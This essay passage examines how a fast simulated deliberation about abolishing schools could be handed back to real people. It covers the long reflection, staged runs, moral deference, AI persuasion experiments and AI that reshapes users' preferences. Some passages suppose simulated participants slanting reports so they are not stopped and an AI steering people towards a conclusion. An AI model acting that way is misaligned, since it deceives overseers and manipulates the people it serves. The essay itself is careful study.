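Nobody would need to argue over a veto if the participants never got so far ahead of the parents. Real people could do all the reflecting themselves at ordinary speed, or the operators could pause the simulation every so often so that everyone outside it can catch up.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done most to popularise the slow version, called the long reflection. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It then reflects on what it truly wants, and afterwards sets about achieving its potential. Ord holds that during the second phase, people need to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before they take any bold step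 that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. The economist Hanson (2021) quotes Ord's account at length in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* and then attacks the proposal.

MacAskill has described the idea mostly in interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He defends this length by pointing out that humanity may be around for billions of years. If it lasts for one billion, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as seven hours of an eighty-year life, and few people would think seven hours too long to spend choosing a career.

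In the meantime, MacAskill wants people to keep their options open. They could pursue things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation, but they would not settle other star systems or commit themselves to one theory of ethics. He hopes that well-informed people with so much time would converge, and says that if they didn't, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there is a right answer. Even then, they might compromise, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss.

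MacAskill also considers a scenario close to the running case, in which obedient AI systems run the economy and people tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths, but he thinks this would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He would rather have AI systems produce moral arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people make the judgements or hand them over very gradually. He would presumably let the operators run their simulation and publish its arguments against schools, but not let them close a school because of it.

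Suppose the population debates schooling at ordinary speed for a thousand years instead. The mother in the running case takes part for forty or fifty years, perhaps changes her mind a little, and dies. Some thirty generations later, people who grew up among home-educating neighbours close the last schools, and hardly anyone finds it strange. Nobody ever has to live under values that arrived overnight. But the mother has no more control over the conclusion than in the fast run, and she might be just as appalled if she could see it. She never has to live under it because she dies first. That may be enough for her, since most people accept that their distant descendants will disagree with them.

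The AI safety writer Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, objects that the name "long reflection" implies that people mainly lack time. He thinks they are also bad at philosophy, overconfident about their ability at it, preoccupied with status, and easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He proposes a long self-correction, in which humanity slowly repairs such flaws before it builds extremely powerful technology. Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years, and at most millions, because a longer delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. He also intended it to happen before anyone builds a superintelligence, with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers. MacAskill has since suggested a broader aim, viatopia, for a world that already has superintelligence.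 The research organisation Forethought defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

Dai is hopeful mainly because humans seem to have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, though he finds it mysterious how they did it. If nobody knows which features of ordinary life produced the progress, engineers who want to speed it up can't tell which ones they can safely leave out of a simulation. This is a better argument for slowness than the size of humanity's future, because a debate in the real world keeps all of those features.

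### Protecting deliberation from competition

Slow reflection could still go badly, because people's values also change for reasons that have little to do with argument. The AI researcher Christiano distinguishes deliberation, in which people think about what they want, learn from each other and settle their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns, buy advertisements and fight wars. Competition favours whatever views help people win, and Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition enough to derail deliberation.

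Suppose a town closes its schools after a long debate, while a neighboring town keeps its schools open. Employers who want trained workers move to the neighboring town, and within ten years the first town has reopened its schools. Its people have learned that schools attract employers, but not much about how children should live.

One remedy would be to pause competition until everyone has finished thinking. Christiano thinks this would be hard, because it would mean halting any economic development that could give somebody an advantage later. He prefers to separate deliberation from competition. AI systems would make money for people and keep them safe while they deliberated at their own pace, and people would decide how to use the money once they knew what they wanted. The town could then keep its schools closed for thirty years without going bankrupt. This only works if the AI systems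 do what their owners want, since otherwise the systems would become competitors too.

Christiano expects much of this future to look familiar. The kinds of moral change we trust most involve people talking, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations, and he wants humanity to change slowly enough to remain stable. He can imagine an AI eventually working out what humans would want without consulting any of them, but only once everyone is ready, many years after this first becomes possible. On this view, the population's vote in the running case may have been reasonable but held a few generations too early.

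He admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side. An important part of deliberation is hearing a good argument from someone who believes it, but the same conversation gives each person a chance to manipulate the other, and a motive to become smarter first in order to do so. People could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and they might not trust each other when they met again.

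Slow deliberation can also make people miss the chance to agree. Alice and Bob might readily promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will end up more powerful. If they talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may win before they have promised anything. Christiano suggests they could agree in advance to divide resources later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have decided without knowing who would be more powerful. This would be a more modest use of simulation than the thousand-year run, because Alice and Bob would be predicting a single bargain between people much like themselves.

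Competition can also expose mistakes. Suppose a town stops teaching children to read because a popular theory says that reading dulls the imagination. Normally, parents would reconsider when their children couldn't find work. If AI systems provided everyone's income, the theory might last for centuries. Christiano worries about this and doesn't claim to have a settled answer. He once guessed that about 10 percent of the future's potential value would be lost through mistakes in deliberation that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent through mistakes that are harder to avoid. A critic in the same discussion thought the total loss could easily exceed half.

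If the critic is closer to the truth, peace and plenty of time will not be nearly enough. Participants in the fast run have even less to correct their mistakes than people deliberating in the real world. For example, unless the engineers give them a realistic economy, they could stop teaching reading in year 200 and face no consequences.

### Whether anyone could hold the world still

Hanson thinks a long reflection would need far more control than its supporters realise. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Schooling, for example, would be hard to undo because working hours, examinations and the job market have all adapted to it. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this coordination should be called "world government".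 People would also get used to a static world. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the pause might last forever. He allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

In his reply to Dai, Ord calls this an attack on a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection is over, and that they are concerned with radical ones such as superintelligence or spreading throughout the galaxy. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, however, describes the long reflection as a period in which mankind avoids any irreversible decisions, which would cover much more.

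A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the essay, suggests firmly opposing only changes that can't be reversed even in principle. Hanson replies that reversibility depends on cost and coordination, and that if people will pay enough, it isn't clear that any choice is irreversible except one that leads to extinction.

Hanson seems right that there is no sharp boundary, but a treaty could still list a few forbidden steps. The shorter the list, the less it would protect people's values. A ban on superintelligence and space settlement would not need a world government, but schools would still be subject to the slow drift that Hanson describes, in which nobody decides on the outcome. A ban broad enough to stop that drift would need roughly the world government he fears.

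In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and people should reflect before making such a momentous choice. They should also reflect before enhancing their own intelligence, even if they are doing it to reflect better.

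Keeping the reflection going would also be hard. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and Stocker asks why they would sacrifice their own interests for people further removed from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A group that broke the agreement might get the galaxy to itself. He argues that if everyone knows they could gain by breaking the agreement, everyone also knows it can't last. His conclusion is too strong, because the threat of punishment could make breaking it unattractive. But an authority able to enforce the agreement for 10,000 years would have to be very powerful, and Stocker expects it to be authoritarian.

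He also questions whether undisturbed philosophers would do better work. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and the philosophers of the long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. He doesn't expect a final answer either, because good ways of life can be incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were. He wonders why people would ever want to stop if they could enjoy 10,000 years of philosophy together.

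Stocker thinks the best reply to some of this is that the reflection might not need to be long. He cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to around 10³⁶ computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. Finishing the reflection in a few days would remove much of the temptation to break it. But people would have to build the computer first, and he compares that process to the long reflection. The operators in the running case, for example, would have to decide what counts as a good argument before they could program anyone to look for one.

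One commenter on another forum doubts that an AI could keep the world safe for reflection without influencing the result. Suppose someone complains that it is unfair for him to have less influence on humanity's values just because he hates posting on Facebook. If the AI ignores such complaints, the people who post the most may capture the future. If the AI compensates everyone who has a reasonable complaint, the commenter asks whether the long reflection becomes "a stage performance of CEV with human actors". The commenter suspects that an AI clever enough to block only the harmful influences could calculate the result without having people act it out.

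This is a good objection to an AI that manages the debate in detail. It is weaker against one that only prevents violence and fraud, since an AI can do that without knowing which side ought to win. The commenter also assumes that only the answer matters. If people have to live through a change of values for the new values to be theirs, even a stage performance gives them something the calculation doesn't, as long as the actors are free to depart from the script.

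### Stopping the machine at intervals

The operators could combine the two approaches by running the simulation in short stages. They might simulate 50 subjective years, which takes about 26 minutes, then stop and publish a report. Over the next year, the parents would discuss the report, try some of its suggestions and write objections for the participants. Then they would vote on whether to continue. Twenty stages would cover the thousand years in about two decades, and the machine would be idle for nearly all of that time. A commenter on Dai's essay recommends that society as a whole proceed in a similar way, by inching forward, seeing what happens and deliberating about what to do next.

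The parents would have more influence than the Last Judge, who can only say yes or no to a finished outcome. The year between stages would also give a mother time to start learning to value what the participants see in life without schools, a process Callard calls aspiration.

A small model helps to show when this would work. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. Let g(*k*) be the gap between the proposal in the *k*th report and the originals' own values when they read it. Each stage moves the proposal *s* = 4 units further from its starting point. The originals accept a report if the gap is no more than *t* = 10 units. Between reports, they close a fraction *a* of the gap by thinking about the proposal and trying it out. The gap therefore follows

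g(1) = *s*, and g(*k* + 1) = (1 − *a*) · g(*k*) + *s*.

| Fraction closed between stages | Gap at reports 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | The gap tends to 8, and every stage passes |
| *a* = 0.25 | 4, 7, 9.25, 10.94 | The fourth stage fails |
| *a* = 0 | 4, 8, 12 | The third stage fails |

If the run continued regardless, the gap would approach *s*/*a*. So the originals will accept every report as long as *s*/*a* is no more than *t*, which here means they must close at least 40 percent of the gap each time.

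If the operators ran ten stages without stopping, the originals would face a gap of 40 units, four times the largest they would accept, and would reject the proposal. If the operators stopped to report after each stage and *a* were 0.5, the gap at the tenth report would be just under 8, and the originals would accept the same proposal, supported by the same arguments. Staging can therefore prevent a rejection caused only by showing the originals too much at once.

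The operators could also adjust the schedule. If *a* is 0.25, they could move the proposal by only 2.5 units per stage, or wait two years between reports instead of one. Over two years, the originals would close about 44 percent of the gap, and the gap would level off at around 9 units. Neither change helps if *a* is 0, as with a father whose mind is made up. He will refuse once the proposal is more than 10 units away, however slowly it gets there. The model treats the population as one person, but a real vote could pass every year even if a third of the parents were like him.

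The operators could instead replace the participants after each stage with new ones built from the originals as they are at that point. Every proposal would then start from the originals' current values, and the gap would always be 4. But the deliberation would move no faster than the originals. With *a* = 0.25, the originals would move only one unit a year, and a proposal 40 units from the start would take 37 stages to appear instead of ten. This process would be close to the long reflection, but with a machine suggesting each topic.

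If the run stops for votes, participants who know that the parents can end it may slant their reports to keep it going, for example by leaving out bad news. The operators may be tempted to raise *a* with advertising. *a* could also be 0.5 both for parents who have come to understand the case against schools and for parents who are tired of hearing it, so the model cannot distinguish the two groups.

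### Where small steps can lead

With *a* = 0.5, the originals have moved about 32 units by the time they read the tenth report. By the hundredth, the proposal is 400 units from where it started, and the originals have approved every stage and moved about 392 units. The model doesn't take into account whether the proposal is good, so the numbers would be the same if the participants were gradually concluding that children should start factory work at five.

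The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case that shows what can go wrong when somebody accepts every step. Portmore quotes much of it in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?* A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, and he receives a large payment each time he turns it up. He may never turn it down.

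Each week, the man seems to have an excellent reason to turn the dial, because he gets the money and feels no worse. But if he always does so, he reaches 1,000 after about nineteen years, in such pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. His preferences are circular, since he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Portmore notes that such preferences are quite common. A smoker who plans to quit may always prefer to quit after one more cigarette, though she would rather quit now than never.

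Suppose each report on schooling recommends cutting one weekly lesson in exchange for free time that the children enjoy. Parents can't see much difference between thirty lessons and twenty-nine, or between twenty-nine and twenty-eight, so they accept every report. After thirty reports there are no lessons left, and parents who compared this with the original school might want it back.

The parents are worse off than the man with the dial in one respect, because their standards change along with the proposals. He dislikes pain as much as he did at the start, so he eventually finds out that he has gone too far. The parents may be perfectly content with a final proposal that would rightly have horrified them at the start. But the rules could allow them to go back, which he can't do. The operators could require them to compare each proposal with the original schools as well as with the last report,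 and could keep some ordinary schools open for comparison. The man can make similar comparisons, since he may try out different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to its previous position.

A commenter on Dai's essay suggests keeping the values of 2026 as a reference point. If nearly everyone comes to embrace something that people in 2026 would hate, the most likely explanation may be that some all-consuming ideology has taken over. The commenter acknowledges that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands. The rule would work better as a reason to examine a change for longer than as a reason to reject it. If the thirtieth report would have appalled the parents who read the first, people could spend five years examining it instead of one.

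It is harder to say when the man should stop. On one view, he should turn the dial this week because he could then stop, and he would prefer that to staying where he is. On another, he shouldn't turn it even once, because he will have just as good a reason to turn it again next week and won't stop until the dial reaches 1,000. Portmore rejects both views, arguing that at some settings the man could go further only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, and that nobody can be required to do that, even if the man would prefer the next setting.

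The parents may be in a similar position. A mother who has no complaint about the sixth report could still vote to stop because she can see where the series is heading. In the model, she accepts any report within 10 units, but looking further ahead is not irrational. However, her caution could deprive her of a real improvement, just as similar caution could have delayed abolition.

### What waiting costs

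If schooling does harm children, twenty years of staging would harm everyone who went to school during those years. Supporters of the long reflection usually compare the loss from delay with the value of the whole future. Christiano once estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. On that estimate, waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than that. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* credits the underlying argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

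The argument is strong for decisions about other galaxies, but it hardly applies to children who are at school now. For them, the answer depends on how likely the verdict is to be right and how easily anyone could undo the closure. Suppose that an irreversible closure, if the verdict were wrong, would do as much harm as a hundred years of schooling if the verdict were right, and that twenty years of staging would catch half of all wrong verdicts. If *p* is the probability that the verdict is right, staging causes an expected 20*p* years' worth of harm and prevents 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is about 71 percent, so the population should wait if it is less confident than that. If it could reverse a mistaken closure after only ten years' worth of harm, staging would prevent just 5(1 − *p*), and waiting would make sense only if *p* were below 20 percent. These numbers are also invented,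 but they show that making the closure reversible can be a better precaution than delaying it.

Waiting is also less valuable if the worst mistakes happen by accident. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that most of the suffering in bad futures will probably come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, and much less from careful people acting on conclusions they reached after years of thought. If so, a society could spend centuries improving its values and still lose control of the future by accident. Others object that the long reflection is too slow, because advanced AI may settle the important questions within a century or two. Perhaps partly for this reason, some people now take seriously a version that lasts only weeks, in which very fast AI systems do most of the thinking. But for the parents, this would be nearly the same as the thousand-year run.

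Some people value a slow pace for its own sake, not only because it might lead to better conclusions or easier acceptance. They don't want to lose familiar things too quickly or to grow up faster than they would like. A mother might come to agree that schools should be abolished and still want her son to finish school with his friends. If the operators closed the schools immediately, they would be right about schools but would disregard something she values. An accurate simulation should show this preference at the start, but it may be gone by year 1000, because someone who has lived for a thousand years is unlikely to feel rushed by a change that takes ten.

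Others object to waiting. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson says he would prefer an unconstrained Age of Em, the future dominated by brain emulations that he describes in his book of that name, to an eternal long reflection. When another participant suggests that such a world would contain very little of what we value, Hanson answers that it would contain a great deal of what he values, probably more than today's world.

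Different communities could perhaps move at different speeds. One town might close its schools this year and another in fifty years, with AI systems making sure that neither lost out to the other. This might satisfy adults who disagree only about the pace. But few abolitionists would have been content to let each slave state choose its own pace, and someone who has become convinced that schooling seriously harms children would likewise object, because they would believe the slower town was still harming its children.

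## Whether the result can be explained without deference or manipulation

The operators eventually have to tell people a conclusion those people did not reach themselves, whether the simulation runs in a day or in stages over twenty years. They could announce only the verdict against schools, or they could also explain the reasons. They could instead lead the parents through a shortened version of the deliberation, in which the parents argue about the main points in turn and learn the participants' conclusion only at the end.

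| Way of handing back the result | What a parent does | Acceptance she could reach | What might be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing the verdict | Hears it at 4:45 p.m. | On sight | Trust in the machine |
| Explaining the reasons | Reads and asks questions for some weeks | After explanation | Trust in whoever explains, or the effect of skilful persuasion |
| Leading her through a shortened deliberation | Argues with other parents for some months | After reflection, if the short version is comparable to the long one | Arriving where the guide always meant to take her |

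If Yudkowsky is right that showing people the reasoning would harm them, the operators can only announce the verdict.

### Taking the verdict on trust

A father who relies on the machine's conclusion that schooling is wrong, without understanding the reasons for it, is practising moral deference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) contrasts this with deference about science. Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases have taken a physicist's word for it, and this seems normal. It seems much odder to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says it is.

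The philosopher Alison Hills thinks the deferring person lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and can work out what to think about a new case. The father can do neither. If he takes his son out of school because of the machine's verdict, and the verdict is true, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Landes and colleagues collect further objections, including that deference is inauthentic and that it limits what a person can contribute to the moral life of her community. This last objection matters most when a whole population defers to the same run, because nobody is then left to notice a mistake, whereas a father who defers alone still has neighbours who can argue with him.

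Sarah McGrath has asked why moral deference should seem odd. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and believing those people ought to be as sensible as believing a chemist. One explanation she has explored is that nobody can check a moral expert independently. Anyone can check a forecast of rain against the next day's weather, but people can judge a moral adviser's record only by the moral opinions they already hold. The parents might be reassured to hear that the participants still condemn slavery, but this shows only that the participants are right about something the parents already knew, which is weak evidence that they are right about schools.

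Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony as an ordinary practice. People often ask friends for moral advice, especially when they suspect that anger or self-interest is clouding their judgement, and it would be strange to ask for advice and then refuse on principle to believe it. A mother who works as a teacher has a good reason to listen to someone whose salary isn't at stake. Where deference does look bad, Sliwa thinks the problem may not be deference itself but something else, such as the difficulty of knowing whom to trust on a controversial question. Schooling would become a very controversial question at 4:46 p.m., so even on her view the parents would need some reason to think that this adviser is reliable.

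People can give the machine's verdict some weight without fully accepting it. A mother who was 5 percent confident that schooling seriously harms children might become 30 percent confident after the announcement. That could be enough for her to start reading about the question, or to keep her son at home on the mornings when he begs to stay, but it is hardly enough to justify closing his school. Many people might reasonably change their minds this much on the first evening, from the announcement alone.

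### A source who used to be you

The mother might trust her own counterpart more than a stranger, because the counterpart began with her beliefs and loyalties. If the verdict is about what she would value after a thousand years of thought, no one could be a better source than an accurate simulation of her. But if it is that schooling wrongs children, a wise stranger may judge better. The counterpart started out overlooking whatever the mother overlooked at eight o'clock because of how she grew up. A hundred strangers from different countries who reached the same view independently would therefore give her better evidence than a hundred copies of herself.

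The counterpart would also be unusually good at manipulating the mother, because she knows things a stranger would have to guess, such as that the mother cried on her son's first day at school and which of her late father's remarks about teachers still bother her. The counterpart could use this knowledge without malice. Someone who has been certain for 400 years that children are suffering may think it kind to say whatever works, much as a parent exaggerates the danger of a road to a toddler.

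### Six hundred years of reading

Suppose the operators want the parents to understand the reasons. A participant who talks for 8 hours a day at 150 words a minute says 72,000 words a day, which comes to about 26.3 billion words in a thousand years. A parent who reads at 250 words a minute, also for 8 hours a day, would need

1,000 × 150 / 250 = 600 years

to read them all. If she reads for an hour every evening for a year, she gets through about 5.5 million words, or one word in every 4,800. A summary that she could read in forty minutes would hold about 10,000 words, or one in 2.6 million. All of this is for a single participant.

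Any explanation therefore leaves material out, and somebody has to choose what to include. Most of the 26.3 billion words are presumably small talk and repetition, and a student can learn physics without reading Newton's letters. If the operators select an argument that the mother can check for herself, it doesn't matter what they left out. But it matters a great deal if the argument depends on the omitted material. For instance, the summary might describe only the three family experiments that went well out of forty, or leave out an objection that the participants stopped discussing in year 310 because its last supporter was tired of being ridiculed.

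The operators can also choose among honest summaries. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggests that AI might persuade better than people do partly because it can write many replies and use the most persuasive one. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 summaries of the case against schools, none containing a false sentence. On average a summary persuades 30 percent of parents, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, the most persuasive summary should persuade about 46 percent (30 + 3.24 × 5). Somebody who wanted to keep the schools could send out the least persuasive, which should persuade about 14 percent. With these invented numbers, whoever picks the summary could move the result by around 30 points without lying.

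The operators would have a model of every parent, so they could also write each parent a separate summary. It is unclear how much they would gain by doing this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. One group of researchers reported that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another reported only small effects and found that the amount of factual content mattered more. But a psychological profile is much cruder than a working model of the reader, on which the operators could test every draft before sending one.

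### What a persuasive machine can do in a quarter of an hour

The best current evidence on explanation by AI comes from conversations about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

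AI systems moved people by about 13.9 points relative to that group, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and did less well than the AI even though they had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Coaching 43 of the debaters against the AI that had beaten them closed only part of the gap.

The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only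 75 percent. People were very bad at telling accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

This is a reason to doubt that people's acceptance of a result shows it was explained well. An explainer with a thousand years of argument to draw on would never run out of claims. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. If 80 percent of parents opposed closing the schools, 48 percent of those switched, and no supporters changed their minds, support would rise from 20 percent to about 58 percent in a quarter of an hour, enough for the operators to win a referendum held that day.

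A majority won through these conversations would probably disappear within ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies once more. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A population could therefore test whether it really accepted the verdict by waiting ten months and voting again. A majority that disappears when the conversations stop is a poor basis for treating a question as settled, although the fading doesn't show that the original arguments were bad, since people forget good arguments too.

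The AI could sway people less in the running case than in the experiments, because the experimental systems had instructions to persuade, whereas honest operators would instruct theirs to inform. Most people also care more about their children's school than about a policy a researcher has picked for them. But the effect could last longer in the running case, because the parents would hear from the AI more than once. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

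### Reasons that do no work

A mother who accepts the verdict after reading the explanation may still be deferring. She might see several pages of sensible prose, conclude that somebody has thought about it properly, and agree for that reason. To an observer, she would look the same as someone who had been convinced by the explanation itself.

Landes and colleagues tried to separate the two, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. They first showed 189 people in Britain short pieces of advice written by ChatGPT. Some participants believed ChatGPT was the author, and others believed a philosopher with a doctorate was. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them equally in both cases.

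In the next experiment, 490 people put questions to a chatbot before it advised them on a dilemma. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half absurd ones, such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. The people who got absurd answers rated the chatbot far lower, but its advice changed their minds about the dilemma just as much. McGrath's explanation for why moral deference seems odd was that people can't check a moral adviser's record. These participants had a record to judge the chatbot by, and it didn't affect how much the advice swayed them.

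The last experiment varied the reasons the chatbot gave. All 663 participants judged a dilemma, consulted the chatbot on other matters, and then received its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons with the recommendation. Another got no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. The third got nonsensical reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), the average answer of the first two groups together fell from 25.3 to 16.9, with no significant difference between them. The group given nonsensical reasons moved about 7 points towards altruism.

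Landes and colleagues conclude that people check moral advice from AI for signs that something is wrong and follow it if they find none. This may underestimate how much reasons can influence people. The restated dilemma still mentioned the online offer of $300, and the extra $100 is the main reason to break the promise, so people who were given no reasons could easily have thought of that one themselves. Parents given a verdict against schools without reasons could not do the same. The effects were also modest, and the advice was only four sentences long, so it gave little explanation.

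Even so, the study makes it hard to trust what people say about why they agree. Those who received good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although they had moved no further than those who received none. A parent who says that the arguments convinced her could be mistaken in the same way. The political experiments also leave it unclear why people agree. More claims persuaded more people, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may simply take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

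### When the guide knows the destination

Leading the parents through a shortened deliberation ought to reduce these problems, because the parents would have to do some of the thinking themselves. A group of twenty might meet every Saturday for a year. In March they would discuss the doubt that started the argument in the simulation, and in June the families who tried living without schools. Each time, they would say what they thought before hearing what the simulated participants had thought.

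The obvious danger is that the guide, who knows how the discussion is supposed to end, could steer the group there while its members believe they are choosing freely. The guide decides which doubt comes first, how long the defenders of schools get to speak, and when the group is ready to move on.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how an AI guide could go wrong even if its designers wanted nothing except to satisfy people. They study systems whose actions change the preferences by which people judge them. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the total over *n* steps is

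−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2),

which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores, each given at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it has at least three steps to work with. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him pays off in a single step.

Acceptance after explanation is a final opinion of this kind. If the operators train an AI guide to get as many parents as possible to endorse the verdict by December, the training will favour whatever produces endorsement, whether or not it helps the parents understand. Scoring the guide by the parents' original opinions would avoid this, but the guide would then resist even well-founded changes of mind. In Bob's case, a system that learned his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist would keep him one, and would pull him back if he recovered. Similarly, a guide that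 served the opinions the parents held at eight in the morning would keep defending schools, however good the case against them.

The operators might prefer to serve the values that the participants reached. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems, and they class CEV with those that treat one set of preferences as correct. They see nothing wrong with this if the choice is right, but somebody has to make it, and acting on the chosen preferences may lead the person to reject them. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and once he becomes a poet, he hates it. Similarly, an AI that pushed a mother into life without schools because the participants value it might leave her tired, lonely and more devoted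 to schools than before.

Scores like Bob's can't distinguish manipulation from teaching. A boy who dreads water might give his first swimming lesson −100 and every later one +100, and most people would be glad somebody took him. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The difference between Bob and the boy has to come from something other than the scores, such as whether the new beliefs are true or how the change came about.

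In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the AI researcher Ammann sets the task of making sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes values as "malleable, rather than fixed", so a system that froze them would also interfere with people. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever values result. In Ammann's example, Daniel comes to love jazz by his own effort, much like Callard's newcomer to classical music. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Loving jazz isn't wrong, so the objection must be to what the cult did to her.

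Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how much the person directs the change herself and whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Many cases fall in between. For example, Finley watches whatever jazz videos a website recommends and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't look for them either.

A parent in the Saturday group can slow down or leave, but it is harder for her to change the direction of the discussion. Suppose that in June she says the families in the simulation all had two parents at home, and asks about families that don't. If the participants never considered this, the record of their deliberation contains no answer. The operators would have to restart the simulation to get one, and it might change the verdict. If they refuse, she can only follow somebody else's argument, and her agreement at the end is closer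 to acceptance after explanation than to acceptance after reflection.

### Tests of a fair explanation

Researchers have started to turn these distinctions into tests of real AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, has a rubric for judging whether a conversation has distorted someone's values. Two kinds of change don't count as distortion. In values clarification, the AI helps a person put into words something she already valued but had not fully examined. In appropriate moral correction, a person whose position rested on a factual mistake naturally changes it once she has the facts. A discovery that classrooms stunt growth would count as correction, and a verdict that followed from the parents' own beliefs might count as clarification. A standard that the participants first adopted in year 400 would fit neither description.

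*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether an assistant respects values it might find strange. A simulated user states a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and asks for help with a decision where acting on that value would cost her money. The assistant scores well if it helps on her terms and poorly if it steers her towards the option that leaves her with more money. The operators could adapt this test by having a parent ask the explaining AI to help her choose a good school. The AI would fail if it slipped the case against schools into its answer.

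These tests and the accounts of teaching and manipulation would each let something through.

| Test | Evidence that the explanation was fair | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, after Hills | The parent can apply the reasons to cases nobody has discussed with her | She may understand a bad argument perfectly, as a student of astrology can read a new chart |
| Comparing reasons with none, after Landes and colleagues | Parents who get the reasons accept the verdict more often than those who get it bare | The reasons may work by their number or polish, and a result for the group says little about any one parent |
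| The rubric in *Who's in Charge?* | The change corrects a fact or clarifies a value she already held | Her new moral standard may be a real discovery, or the "fact" may be false |
| The adapted version of *HumanAgencyBench* | The AI helps with aims it has arguments against | An AI can behave well when asked for help and still slant the summary |
| Control over the process, after Ammann | She could have slowed, stopped or redirected the change | She may never want to, if nobody shows her what would have made her stop |
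| Unambiguous desirability, from Carroll and colleagues | Every version of her that the process could produce likes its effects at least as well as those of doing nothing | It would often forbid fair explanations, since doing nothing may be the only option that nobody objects to |

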